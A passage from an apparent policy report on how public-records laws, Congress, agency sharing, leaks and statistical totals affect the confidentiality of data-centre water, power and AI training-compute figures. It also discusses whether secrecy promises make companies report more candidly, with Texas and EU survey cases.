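But the utility overstated its position. It called the car-wash ruling a "formal opinion", although a ruling on a records request normally applies only to the information and facts in that request. The Texas Attorney General can give a utility standing permission to withhold smart-meter data, and did so for Corpus Christi in 2022. That permission would not automatically extend to San Antonio, though San Antonio may have its own.

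The utility also said that state law "prohibits" disclosure. Read alone, section 552.1331 only removes the duty to release the data. The Utilities Code does prohibit disclosure, but it may not protect companies. The Texas Legislature's wording in H.B. 872 covers usage and the amounts billed to "the individual", which seems to mean a person.

Corpus Christi has also tested this second law. In 2025 the city released records showing that a cryptocurrency mine had used about 11.6 million gallons of water from May to August. The following summer it refused to release newer figures without the owner's written consent and asked the Attorney General to approve the refusal, according to Texas Observer's *Last Year, a Corpus Christi Cryptomine Guzzled over 11 Million Gallons* (2026). In 2001, however, the city had released information on its ten biggest industrial water users when someone requested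 it, according to the Texas Attorney General's *OR2001-5306* (2001).

The smart-meter exemption depends on how a utility reads its meters. In another 2022 case, the Texas Attorney General ordered a city to release its data because the city had not shown that the data came from an advanced metering system. A data centre's water use could therefore be public if an employee read the meter in person but secret if the meter sent the reading by radio. As utilities replace their old meters, more records become secret without any change in the law.

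The section requires no proof that release would hurt the customer and contains no public-interest test. Requesters may still get totals for groups of customers. The Texas Tribune quotes a researcher at the Houston Advanced Research Center who expects requests for aggregate data to be more successful.

### Google's water use in The Dalles

A similar dispute in Oregon ended with the release of the records. In September 2021, Mike Rogoway, a reporter for *The Oregonian*, asked the city of The Dalles how much water Google's data centres used. The city refused, calling the figures trade secrets. The county's district attorney found that the city had not proved its claim and ordered it to disclose the figures. The city then sued Rogoway and the newspaper, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*.

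Google paid more than $100,000 towards the city's case (Moss, 2022, *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use*). The mayor said that Google was worried about competitors learning how it cools its servers. Google later changed its mind, and in December 2022, after 13 months, the city agreed to release the annual figures for 2012 to 2021, answer requests for later years, and pay the newspaper's legal fees (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*). Google told the Associated Press that it would stop treating site-level water use as a trade secret anywhere in the United States (KNKX, 2022).

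The records showed that the data centres used 355.1 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total and up from 233.3 million two years earlier.

A rival could not have learned much about Google's computing from that figure, which is about 1.34 billion litres. The site would have consumed about 2.7 terawatt-hours of electricity if it used half a litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, but only about 0.7 if it used two litres. Even the correct electricity total would not show how much went to AI rather than search and email. A rival who already knew the electricity use could calculate how much water Google needed per kilowatt-hour, which fits the concern about cooling, but could not work out the number of chips or total FLOP from that ratio.

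Because the two sides settled, no judge decided whether water use can be a trade secret, and the case is not a binding precedent. But it shows how much the type of exemption matters. In Oregon, the city had to prove that the figures were trade secrets, and even then state law would have required their release if the public interest demanded it. To withhold similar figures, a Texas utility only has to show what kind of meter it has.

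### Can Texas keep data-centre locations secret?

Texas's Public Utility Commission and Attorney General's office are also in dispute over a different exemption. In 2025, legislators told the commission to survey data centres and cryptocurrency mines about their energy and water use. The commission sued the Attorney General's office on 5 October 2026 to avoid releasing the county where each facility operates and its water-planning region (Martinez and Goldenstein, 2026, *PUC sues Paxton's office over release of data center records*). It had brought a similar suit over cryptocurrency mines in June 2025 (Straight Arrow News, 2025).

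The commission relies on the Texas Homeland Security Act, so it does not have to show that the locations are commercially valuable. It argues that the locations could help terrorists when combined with other survey answers, such as peak power demand, cooling technology and the utilities that serve each site. It has not asked the court to make the whole survey secret.

If the commission wins, it could still release electricity figures without saying where each facility is. That would be enough for someone studying the industry as a whole, but much less useful to people who live near a site. Withholding locations might hinder a rival less than residents, because the rival could try to match the largest figures to sites it already knew about. The security argument for withholding just the county name also seems weak, since a data centre large enough to interest an attacker is hard to hide.

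The grid operator, ERCOT, treats information about individual projects as private, although it has released some totals by county. It has asked projects for consent to publish their electricity demand, water use and noise levels, but only six of more than 400 had agreed by early December (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*).

### What a non-disclosure agreement can do

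Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before a data centre is built. In Louisiana, such agreements hid negotiations over a project in the town of Boyce from residents, whose surprise Hawkins (2026) reports in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. Developers in Texas also use shell companies, so even someone who finds the right land record may not recognise the buyer (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026, *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers*).

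Courts have held for decades that a confidentiality agreement cannot create an exemption from a public-records law. A California appeals court ruled in *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983) that a city's promise to keep a waste company's financial figures private did not make them exempt. New York's highest court reached a similar result the next year in a case where the state's insurance department had promised insurers confidentiality. If a planning office holds a document that gives a data centre's power demand and no exemption applies, it has to release the document on request, even if the mayor has signed an agreement not to.

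The agreement can still keep much from the public. Records laws require officials to answer requests for documents, but generally don't require them to volunteer what they know. A council member who has signed may refuse to discuss the project at a public meeting, and residents can't request documents about a project they have never heard of. A company can also show officials its plans on a screen without giving them a copy that residents could request.

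An agreement may help the company in a later records dispute too. It is evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect its information, which is one of the conditions for a trade secret. It can also require the public body to warn the company about a request, giving the company time to object or go to court. But the company would still have to meet the other conditions, such as showing that a power-demand figure is commercially valuable.

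In March 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), wrote to state utility regulators, including those of Alabama and Arizona, about these agreements. He asked how many requests for secrecy they had received and from whom, asked for copies, and asked whether they would publish any agreements about data-centre proposals.

In the letters, Blumenthal cited University of Mary Washington research that found that 25 of the 31 Virginia local governments where the researchers could identify a data centre had signed such agreements. Many of the agreements covered basic facts like the number and size of planned sites. He also cited a case in Arizona, where Amazon had tried to stop a Pima County supervisor from discussing a $3.6 billion project.

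### State bills against these agreements

Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills in 2026 to stop public bodies from signing such agreements, but only Delaware's had passed the legislature by late August (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Business groups opposed many of the bills. Florida passed a data-centre law that still lets AI companies sign secret agreements with state agencies (Florida Phoenix, *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*, 2026).

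The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), a bill introduced in February, proposes a strict ban on non-disclosure agreements between prospective data centres and state agencies, cities, towns or counties. It would void any prohibited agreement and require its publication.

A bill in North Dakota would apply to industrial projects more generally. In September its supporters proposed an amendment that would let agencies keep signing confidentiality agreements for information that state law already makes confidential or exempt, according to News From The States (2026). Governor Kelly Armstrong had argued that without the amendment, the state-owned bank could promise confidentiality to a farm applying for a loan but not to an ethanol plant.

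The amendment is reasonable, and it shows that even a successful ban would change little about the exemptions themselves. A developer could still withhold a genuine trade secret, but it could no longer stop officials from discussing other information, including facts they would have to disclose if someone knew to ask.

For AI developers, the most important of those facts is probably how much power a planned site will draw. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a rival who saw a request for 100 megawatts could estimate that the site would hold about 71,000 chips. Officials often learn the planned power draw years before the site opens, when a rival would have the most time to respond. A developer has a real commercial reason to keep the figure secret then, but it should have to justify that secrecy under the state's trade-secret exemption, where someone can challenge the claim.

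## How protected figures still get out

The laws described so far mostly control what officials may release to the public. They do much less to stop Congress or another agency from requesting a developer's figures, and they will not stop an intruder. A rival can also sometimes calculate a protected figure from numbers the government lawfully publishes.

### What Congress can obtain

FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. An agency can use Exemption 4 to keep a FLOP total from a journalist but not from a congressional committee, as Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) explains. In practice, this helps committees and their chairs, because agencies generally treat a member of Congress who acts alone like any other requester.

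The separate secrecy laws rarely let an agency withhold records from Congress either. Courts have held that agencies and companies can't withhold documents from Congress just because a law restricts public disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Giving a document to a committee is not public disclosure. In *Ashland Oil* (1976), the D.C. Circuit allowed the Federal Trade Commission to send a House subcommittee an oil company's estimates of natural gas reserves, even though the company considered them trade secrets and had tried to stop the transfer.

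On this reasoning, a committee could probably get the answers to the Commerce Department's 2024 survey, even though section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act lets only the President release them publicly. An official who is willing to share the answers but worries about the criminal penalty can ask for a "friendly subpoena", a formal demand that gives the official a legal justification for disclosing them.

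Companies' answers to EIA surveys are harder for Congress to obtain. CIPSEA preserves Congress's access for statistical purposes, including oversight of the agency's statistical work, which implies that a committee can't use an answer to investigate the company that gave it. The Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress, may apply to EIA for individual answers, but only to develop statistical evidence.

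If a department refuses to cooperate, the committee has few quick options. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute an official who defies a subpoena on the President's instructions. A statute lets the Senate sue to enforce subpoenas, but it excludes officials who assert a governmental privilege, and the House has no such statute. One House committee's lawsuit to make a former White House counsel testify went back and forth in the appeals court until a 2021 settlement led to a closed-door interview.

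A committee can usually avoid this fight by asking the developer instead. Section 705(d) restricts what the government does with a survey answer, but it does not protect the company's own training records from a subpoena. The company can't claim executive privilege, and committees do not consider themselves bound even by the attorney-client privilege, which courts created. The subpoena needs a legislative purpose, but any subject on which Congress could pass a law qualifies. A developer could hardly argue that training compute doesn't qualify when several bills to regulate frontier AI have already been drafted.

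### What a committee can publish

Once a committee has a figure, courts will seldom stop the committee from publishing it. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the D.C. Circuit said that courts presume committees will "exercise their powers responsibly", and courts cannot block a disclosure that serves a valid legislative purpose. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in hearings, but generally not over their press releases, so a member takes less legal risk by reading a FLOP total aloud at a hearing than by posting it online.

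Export filings have more protection, because the full committee must approve publication of anything a company submitted in confidence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave that approval in October 2021, when it voted to release licensing data that the Commerce Department had provided in May at the request of Michael McCaul, the senior member of the committee's Republican minority. The documents showed 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers to the Chinese chip maker SMIC (Reuters, 2021).

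Those were totals for each buyer, which reveal little when the goods range from phone parts to factory equipment. Similar totals for AI chips would reveal more, because rivals know roughly what each chip costs and could estimate how many a buyer was getting. The true number might be lower, since a licensed sale may not take place.

A committee can also get a developer's figures from its suppliers. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about records that Nvidia had produced at the committee's request. The letter, now on the committee's website, quoted an internal Nvidia statement that DeepSeek's V3 model needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). DeepSeek had published that number in December 2024, so the letter did not reveal a secret. But the committee could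 have published a private figure without DeepSeek's consent, and confidentiality clauses that bind regulators would not have applied, because the records came directly from Nvidia.

Congress occasionally restricts its own access to confidential information. Only three committees can routinely get individual tax returns. Any other committee needs a House or Senate resolution that states the purpose and confirms that the information isn't reasonably available elsewhere. It must then read the returns in closed session. A compute-reporting law could copy this arrangement, but the restriction might not be permanent. The Congressional Research Service points out that one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later House or Senate might be able to lift the restriction for itself by resolution.

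### Sharing between agencies

Federal agencies may share information they have collected from companies with each other, unless another law forbids it. The White House budget director can also order them to share it. Under a provision of the U.S. Code (2015), officials who receive the information face the same penalties for leaking it as those who collected it. For example, if the Commerce Department gave a survey answer to the Energy Department, an Energy Department employee who leaked it could go to prison under section 705(d). The figure remains legally protected after it is shared, but more people know it.

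The sharing rules for export filings are more specific. Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange relevant information with one another, and the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* allows sharing with other agencies case by case. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can also see the filings but may pass confidential ones only to Congress. The previous export law was less explicit, so the Department of Justice had to issue an opinion that the law's secrecy clause barred disclosure to the public but not to other federal agencies.

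*Executive Order 14243* (2025), which President Trump signed on 20 March, directed agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" so that they could find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw guidance that hindered this access. *H.R. 6749* (2025), a House bill introduced that December, would write the order into statute.

The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it does not override CIPSEA's ban on using survey answers for enforcement. It has more effect where the law leaves officials a choice, as section 705(d) probably does. A department that once refused to share survey answers as a matter of policy would now need a legal reason. But the order covers access only for finding waste or fraud in government, and a FLOP total would rarely help with that, except perhaps where the developer has a federal contract.

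Companies had a more immediate worry about who the designated officials were. In early 2025 Elon Musk was leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team whose members included former employees of his companies. *DOGE got access to millions of government records* (Dodds) summarises a Washington Post investigation that found the team could see sensitive records at seven or more agencies. At the consumer finance regulator, these reportedly included payment companies' trade secrets, which officials had promised to protect. The Post found no evidence that Musk had seen or used any of this information, or that DOGE staff had copied it.

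NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reported an allegation that data had left the National Labor Relations Board, which holds some proprietary business information. The board said it had investigated and found no breach.

The seven agencies Dodds names do not include the Commerce Department, which holds the 2024 survey answers. But Musk also controlled xAI, a frontier developer, so the same kind of access at Commerce would have let people who had worked for him see the compute figures of xAI's competitors. According to the administration, the team's members had agreed in writing to follow confidentiality laws.

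### Contractors and court cases

Agencies also give company data to contractors who run their computer systems or analyse their surveys. Because the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal employees, a contractor's duty of secrecy often comes from its contract and the agreements its staff sign. Stricter laws do not always prevent leaks. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax agency, leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to The New York Times and ProPublica. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, also the maximum for leaking an answer to an EIA survey.

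Compute data can also come out in private lawsuits. In a copyright or antitrust case, the other side can demand a developer's training records, and the developer can't refuse by citing a FOIA exemption, because FOIA governs only requests to agencies. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the records. The strictest orders usually let only outside lawyers and experts see them, much as the EU does when an accused company asks to see the Commission's file.

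This protection tends to weaken as a case goes on. Judges readily approve confidentiality for documents the two sides merely exchange, but they want stronger reasons before sealing evidence that decides a case. A developer whose FLOP total became central to a trial would have to explain why the public should not know what the judge or jury relied on.

Someone suing a developer could also ask the agency for its copy of the developer's figures. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) that census law protects raw census data from demands in litigation as well as from FOIA requests. Section 705(d) less clearly protects the 2024 survey answers from such demands. A judge might order the department to produce them under a protective order, reasoning that lawyers sworn to secrecy are not members of the public.

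Simple mistakes can defeat a protective order. In June 2023, while the Federal Trade Commission was trying to stop Microsoft from buying the games publisher Activision Blizzard, the court exhibits included a Sony document with its development budgets inked out. Readers could still see through the ink that one game had cost $220 million. A rival would try to calculate this kind of budget from a FLOP total.

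### When intruders get in

In January 2024 an intruder had access for up to three days to a database of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the government on computer security. Companies that handled dangerous chemicals had used the database to file plans for protecting their sites against terrorists. On 20 June, CISA (2024) warned the companies that the intruder might have seen these plans and assessments of each site's weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that anyone had taken data. According to The Record, it had also encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

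Congress had let the law behind the chemical programme expire six months before the intrusion, but the agency still had the files. The Commerce Department may likewise still hold the answers to its 2024 survey, even though the executive order that prompted it is no longer in force. Deleting the answers would remove the risk of a leak, but federal records laws limit what an agency may destroy.

Intruders accessed more than 150,000 staff emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, from June 2023 until early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Monitor. The OCC found that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. It notified Congress of a "major incident" on 8 April 2025, and the OCC (2025) wrote to the banks' chief executives six days later. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, admitted to "long-held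 organizational and structural deficiencies". JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back on what they sent the regulator electronically.

The OCC breach is probably the better guide to the risk for compute data, because a FLOP total fits in one line of an email, whereas officials are likely to leave a chemical plant's long security plan in its database. Even if the AI Office encrypted every Annex XI file it received, the number could still leak through an email in which an official mentioned it to a colleague.

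Neither US agency reported that the exposed data had become public. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, whose staff owe the same treaty duty of secrecy as the AI Office's, disclosed that intruders had accessed documents on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. In that case, some of the material appeared online the next month, and the agency said that whoever published it had first altered some of the correspondence. If someone leaked an altered FLOP total, the developer would have to either leave the false number uncorrected or disclose the real one.

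### How a total can reveal one company's answer

Publishing only totals does not always protect individual companies, because a competitor that contributed to a total can subtract its own share to estimate another's. Suppose four data-centre operators in one state use 600, 250, 40 and 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a statistical agency publishes the total of 900. The second-largest operator can subtract its own 250 and estimate that the largest uses about 650, which is 8.3% too high.

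Many statistical agencies check for this danger with the p-percent rule. The agency chooses a percentage, p, and withholds a total if any contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent. It only has to test the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest, because that is always the most accurate. If T is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest figures, the agency withholds the total when:

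T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The left side is the smaller contributors' combined use, which is also the error in the second-largest operator's estimate of the largest operator's use. In the example it is 900 − 600 − 250 = 50. With p set at 10%, the right side is 60, so the agency must withhold the total. The largest operator can estimate its rival's use less accurately. It would subtract its own 600 from the total and get 300, which is 20% above the rival's actual 250.

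The agency must also prevent anyone from recovering the withheld total from other tables. If it published 5,000 gigawatt-hours for a region and 4,100 for the region's other states combined, anyone could subtract to get the state's total of 900. It would have to withhold another number or merge the state with a neighbour. If the neighbour had two operators using 60 and 40 gigawatt-hours, the combined total would be 1,000, and the second-largest operator's estimate of the largest operator's use would be 150 gigawatt-hours, or 25%, too high. The agency could then publish the combined total.

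The rule assumes that a competitor works alone and knows nothing about the smaller operators. If the second- and third-largest operators in the example shared their figures, they could estimate the largest at 610, within 2% of its actual figure. A competitor that found the third operator's consumption in a local water or power filing could make the same estimate alone.

Totals for frontier AI developers are especially hard to publish safely. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies, and a few of these would probably have done most of the training. Suppose the two leaders used 50 × 10^25 and 30 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and the other thirteen used 4 × 10^25 between them. The second-largest could subtract its own compute from the total and estimate the leader's at 54 × 10^25, only 8% too high. The 10% rule would require the agency to withhold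 this total, even though it covers fifteen companies. If five companies had used 20 × 10^25 each, the total would easily pass the rule, so how evenly compute is divided matters more than the number of companies.

An agency can merge the figures for two neighbouring states, but there is no similar group of frontier developers to combine with this one. It could combine several years of data, though the total would then mostly describe outdated models. Frequent totals can also expose a single company's compute use. If the published figure jumped in a quarter when only one company was known to have finished a large training run, rivals could attribute most of the increase to that company. A broad range, such as "between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27", would be safer, but researchers would learn much less from it about how fast the industry was growing.

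### What a threshold list gives away

A regulator can reveal something about a model's compute without publishing any figures. If a model is on the European Commission's public list of models with systemic risk, its training usually took more than 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed and price in the earlier example, that many operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million.

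For the example model, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, this minimum is only a sixth of the true figure, so a rival would learn little from it. It would reveal more about a small company that nobody expected to be able to afford such a run. The developer may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, and if the Commission then listed the model before its launch, competitors would learn that it was coming.

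A rival can sometimes narrow the estimate by combining two thresholds. California does not publish a list of frontier models, but SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new one, so a report is evidence that the model took more than 10^26 operations. At the same price, that many operations would cost about $139 million. If a developer publishes these reports for some of its models but not for one on the EU list, a rival might infer that the listed model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. This is uncertain because developers can publish similar reports voluntarily, and the Commission can list models below its threshold for other reasons.

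If the Commission also raised its threshold to 10^26 and removed the models that no longer qualified, each removal would show that a model's compute was between the old threshold and the new one. A single threshold is imprecise enough for most developers to accept. But if the Commission sorted the list into tiers starting at 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, it would place the example model between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, and come close to publishing a figure that its officials have a duty to protect.

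### Remedies after a leak

A company that learns of a planned release can try to stop it in court. The Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) describes these reverse-FOIA suits as challenges to a "contemplated" disclosure, so they are of little use once the figure is out. A court order could do little about a FLOP total that was already on the internet, but if only one person has the figure, a judge may still be able to contain the damage. The Department of Justice cites *Myers v. Williams* (1993), in which a judge in Oregon temporarily barred a FOIA requester from disclosing a secret chemical formula that officials had released by mistake.

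After that, the company can only seek money. In the United States, its claim might rest on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and a 1978 law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them. The result depended on what the agency had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

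| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Only limited confidentiality | No, if the agency followed the 1978 law |

The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act, which applied throughout, was "not a guarantee of confidentiality" to companies. A developer that volunteers its FLOP total without a promise of confidentiality would therefore be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. A developer that answered the 2024 survey and asked for confidential treatment would have a better claim, like Monsanto's for the middle period. The government could reply that section 705(d) had always let the President release answers in the interest of national defence, so the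 developer knew the risk when it answered.

A takings claim also requires an authorised government decision to disclose. It would not cover theft by a hacker, and courts generally don't treat an employee's unauthorised leak as a taking. In either case, the company might sue for negligence or misuse of a trade secret, although the government is immune from many claims over decisions that involve official discretion. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), officials had posted details of a drug maker's manufacturing process on a government website. The D.C. Circuit let the company's case proceed because the Trade Secrets Act gave the officials no discretion to publish trade secrets.

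A company can claim damages from EU institutions under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual damage, and a direct link between the breach and the damage. If officials deliberately published a protected FLOP total, that would probably meet the first condition. After a hack, the company would have to show that the Commission had seriously neglected its security duties, and the intrusion alone would not prove this.

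The EU courts have awarded damages for a breach of confidence. Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence of the company's anti-competitive practices. The Commission later handed over documents that allowed the company to identify Adams, and the Swiss police then arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the damage, because Adams had also failed to take sensible precautions. A court might likewise reduce the damages of a developer that never marked its figures as confidential.

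It can be hard to establish who leaked a figure when several bodies hold it. In *Kočner v Europol* (2024), the Court of Justice held that Europol (the EU's police agency) and Slovakia were jointly liable for a leak of a suspect's private messages, so the suspect did not have to prove which was responsible. The award was only €2,000. The ruling relied on a special rule in the law that governs Europol, and the AI Act has no similar rule. If the AI Office, a national authority and an outside expert all had the same FLOP total, the developer might have to find out which one had leaked it.

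Proving the financial loss would probably be harder still. Suppose a rival had already estimated that the example model took between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then learned from a leak that the true figure was 6 × 10^25. The developer would have to show what the rival did differently because of the extra precision, and how many sales the developer lost as a result. The rival would hold the evidence, and could say that it had made a good estimate.

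A leaked plan for a new cluster could cause a loss that is easier to measure. If a chip supplier learned that a developer urgently needed 20,000 chips and raised its $30,000 price per chip by 5%, the developer would pay an extra $30 million. The developer would still have to prove that the supplier raised the price because of the leak rather than general demand.

If an official unlawfully discloses a tax return, US law lets the taxpayer claim at least $1,000 for each disclosure without proving any loss. The Trade Secrets Act, section 705(d) and CIPSEA give companies no comparable claim, and Congress would have to set a far higher minimum for one to matter to a frontier developer.

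## Whether confidentiality produces candid reporting

A company can seldom recover its losses after a leak, so it has to consider the risk before it reports. Officials who defend secrecy argue that companies report more fully when they trust the regulator to keep their figures private. Otherwise, they say, companies leave blanks, distort the numbers or don't answer at all. The argument is plausible, but few people have tested it.

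### Weighing a leak against a fine

A company that cares only about money will report truthfully if the loss it expects from a leak is smaller than the penalty it expects for silence or a false answer:

qL < dF

Here q is the probability of a leak, L is the loss it would cause, d is the probability that the regulator detects a breach of the reporting duty, and F is the fine.

If a developer thinks there is a 2% chance of a leak that would cost it €200 million, its expected loss is €4 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, including for supplying false information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. At that maximum, the expected fine for false reporting exceeds the expected loss from a leak only if the chance of detection is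 above about 1.3% (4 ÷ 300).

If the regulator published the figure instead, the loss would be certain, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. Hardly any regulator catches two-thirds of false answers. On these numbers, a basic promise of secrecy greatly lowers the necessary detection rate, but strengthening that promise adds little. Halving the risk of a leak to 1% would only lower the rate from 1.3% to 0.7%.

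A loss of €200 million is plausible for the plans of a large new cluster but probably too high for the FLOP total of a finished model. If publication would cost the developer only €5 million, the regulator could publish the figure and still deter a false answer with a detection rate of 1.7%. The required rate also depends on the size of the fine, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the fine were €30 million and the €200 million secret had a 2% risk of leaking, deterring a false answer would require a detection rate of about 13%.

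Companies aren't fined for ignoring a voluntary survey, so even a small risk of a leak is a reason not to answer. Confidentiality can make answering almost risk-free, but a company still needs some reason to answer, such as goodwill or the hope of avoiding a compulsory survey later.

The chance of detection also depends on whether the company fails to reply or reports a false number. A regulator that knows whom it asked can see immediately who has not replied, but it needs a meter reading, a training log or a whistleblower to discover a false number. A heavy fine could therefore produce a high response rate and a lot of bad data. The comparison leaves out some reasons for honesty. An engineer may refuse to sign a false figure, and many companies comply because their lawyers tell them to.

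### Reporting to the EU's data-centre database

Larger data centres in the EU are legally required to report, and the secrecy clause that Microsoft proposed has covered their individual figures since the first round. Yet only about 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, reported in that round, according to Schmidt and Joyner, whose figure comes from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025).

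That denominator is uncertain. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* explains that no member state could give full information on how many data centres it had. If 3,000 sites were eligible, the response rate was only 26%.

The secrecy clause was not enough to make most operators report. It may still have helped, because nobody knows how many would have reported without it. The first round therefore can't disprove the Commission's fear that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site.

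Differences between countries suggest that administration mattered as well. Only five member states have more data centres than Ireland, but Ireland's response rate was below the EU average. The same secrecy clause covered operators in every member state, so it can't explain the difference. The first round was also rushed, since the Commission adopted the detailed rules in March 2024 and operators had to report by mid-September. The user manual and reporter guide now on the Commission's website date from September 2025, though earlier versions may have existed.

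Operators were still uneasy in the second round of reporting, in 2025. Concerns over confidentiality "compromised" that reporting, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). Officials were already under a duty not to release the figures, but this did not remove the concerns. Some operators may not have trusted the duty to last, or may have worried about what their own governments would do with the data.

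The Netherlands has since become the first member state to publish its data. If Dutch operators now report less than those in neighbouring countries, that would support the Commission's fear, at least if the published data are detailed enough for operators to mind. If Dutch reporting does not decline, the case for keeping every figure secret will be much weaker.

### Two surveys in Texas

Texas has two surveys that news reports sometimes treat as one. The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, sends data centres a compulsory survey every year. In 2026 the Public Utility Commission also ran a voluntary survey with the board's help, after legislators used the state budget to order a study.

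| | Water board's annual survey | Utility commission's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, with a maximum fine of $500 | No |
| Main questions | Volume and source of water; on-site power generation | Water, cooling, electricity demand and power source |
| Sent to | 341 data centres | Number unclear |
| Answers by the June 2026 hearing | About 17%, or 58 sites | 28 companies with 92 sites |
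| Later answers | About 100 sites by 26 August | 155 sites after the survey reopened in July |

*Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (Hunt, 2026) reported that less than a third of the state's 341 data centres had answered the commission's survey. The 92 sites are 27% of 341, but 341 is the number of data centres on the water board's list, and the 92 also included cryptocurrency mines and projects that had not opened yet. The Texas Tribune reported that it was unclear how many surveys the commission had sent, so nobody could calculate the response rate.

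The response to the water board's survey was poor for something required by law, but a company could decide not to answer without considering confidentiality, because ignoring the survey costs very little. The board can't prosecute anyone and leaves that to local district attorneys. Voltgrid News reported that EIA valued respondents' time at $94.94 an hour in its proposal for a national data-centre survey. At that rate, a form that takes more than about five hours costs more to complete than the maximum fine of $500. If prosecutors charged one in a hundred companies that didn't answer, the expected fine would be $5, the value of about three minutes of work.

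The response rate has also fallen partly because the board has found more data centres to ask. It surveyed only one in 2020, and that one answered. In 2024 it sent about 70 surveys and heard from 18 companies, according to KSST's *Data Center Water Use in Texas Remains Unclear Amid Limited Reporting* (2025). A board official said about a third of data centres responded that year. That is more than 18 out of 70, perhaps because some companies answered for several sites. A third of 70 is about 23, so the number of sites that answered more than doubled by June 2026 even though the percentage roughly halved.

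### Did operators simply not get the survey?

Missing contact details explain some of the non-responses. Texas has no master list of data-centre operators, and officials told a Senate committee that they couldn't be sure they were writing to the right addresses, according to Inside Climate News' *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. The water board had sent reminders and, by July, direct messages to sites that hadn't answered. Between the June hearing and late August, the number of responses rose from about 58 to about 100.

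The commission's total rose from 92 sites to 155 after it reopened its survey for ten days. Reports of the hearings mention no new promise of secrecy during those months. But the reminders coincided with a near-freeze on new grid connections for data centres, which Governor Greg Abbott imposed while the state audited them. This gave operators that wanted a connection a good reason to look cooperative.

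Wrong addresses can't explain most of the remaining nonresponse. Even if a fifth of the board's 341 surveys had gone to the wrong address, the 100 responses would be only 37% of those delivered.

Confidentiality probably explains some of it. Connie Corona, the commission's executive director, told senators that a significant number of operators were worried about confidentiality. At the June hearing, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said agencies could "aggregate and anonymize" the answers in future. That suggests operators didn't think the existing assurances were strong enough.

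They may have been right, because in its lawsuit over the survey the commission is trying to withhold only the sites' locations, which would be odd if it had promised operators complete confidentiality. State senator Charles Perry told the August hearing that there would be no confidentiality at all on water, because companies were asking for a public resource.

The senators discussed refusing to connect a data centre to the water supply until its operator answers. This would give the operator a far stronger reason to answer than a better secrecy clause would, because even a short delay to a large data centre could cost millions of dollars, compared with a $500 fine.

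### Will EIA's surveys settle the question?

EIA's voluntary pilots could have shown how companies respond when there is no fine, but Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November. EIA used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviewed operators in person around Washington, DC. If it publishes response rates by region, they might show whether companies are more open when they can speak to an official, though companies in the three regions may differ in other ways.

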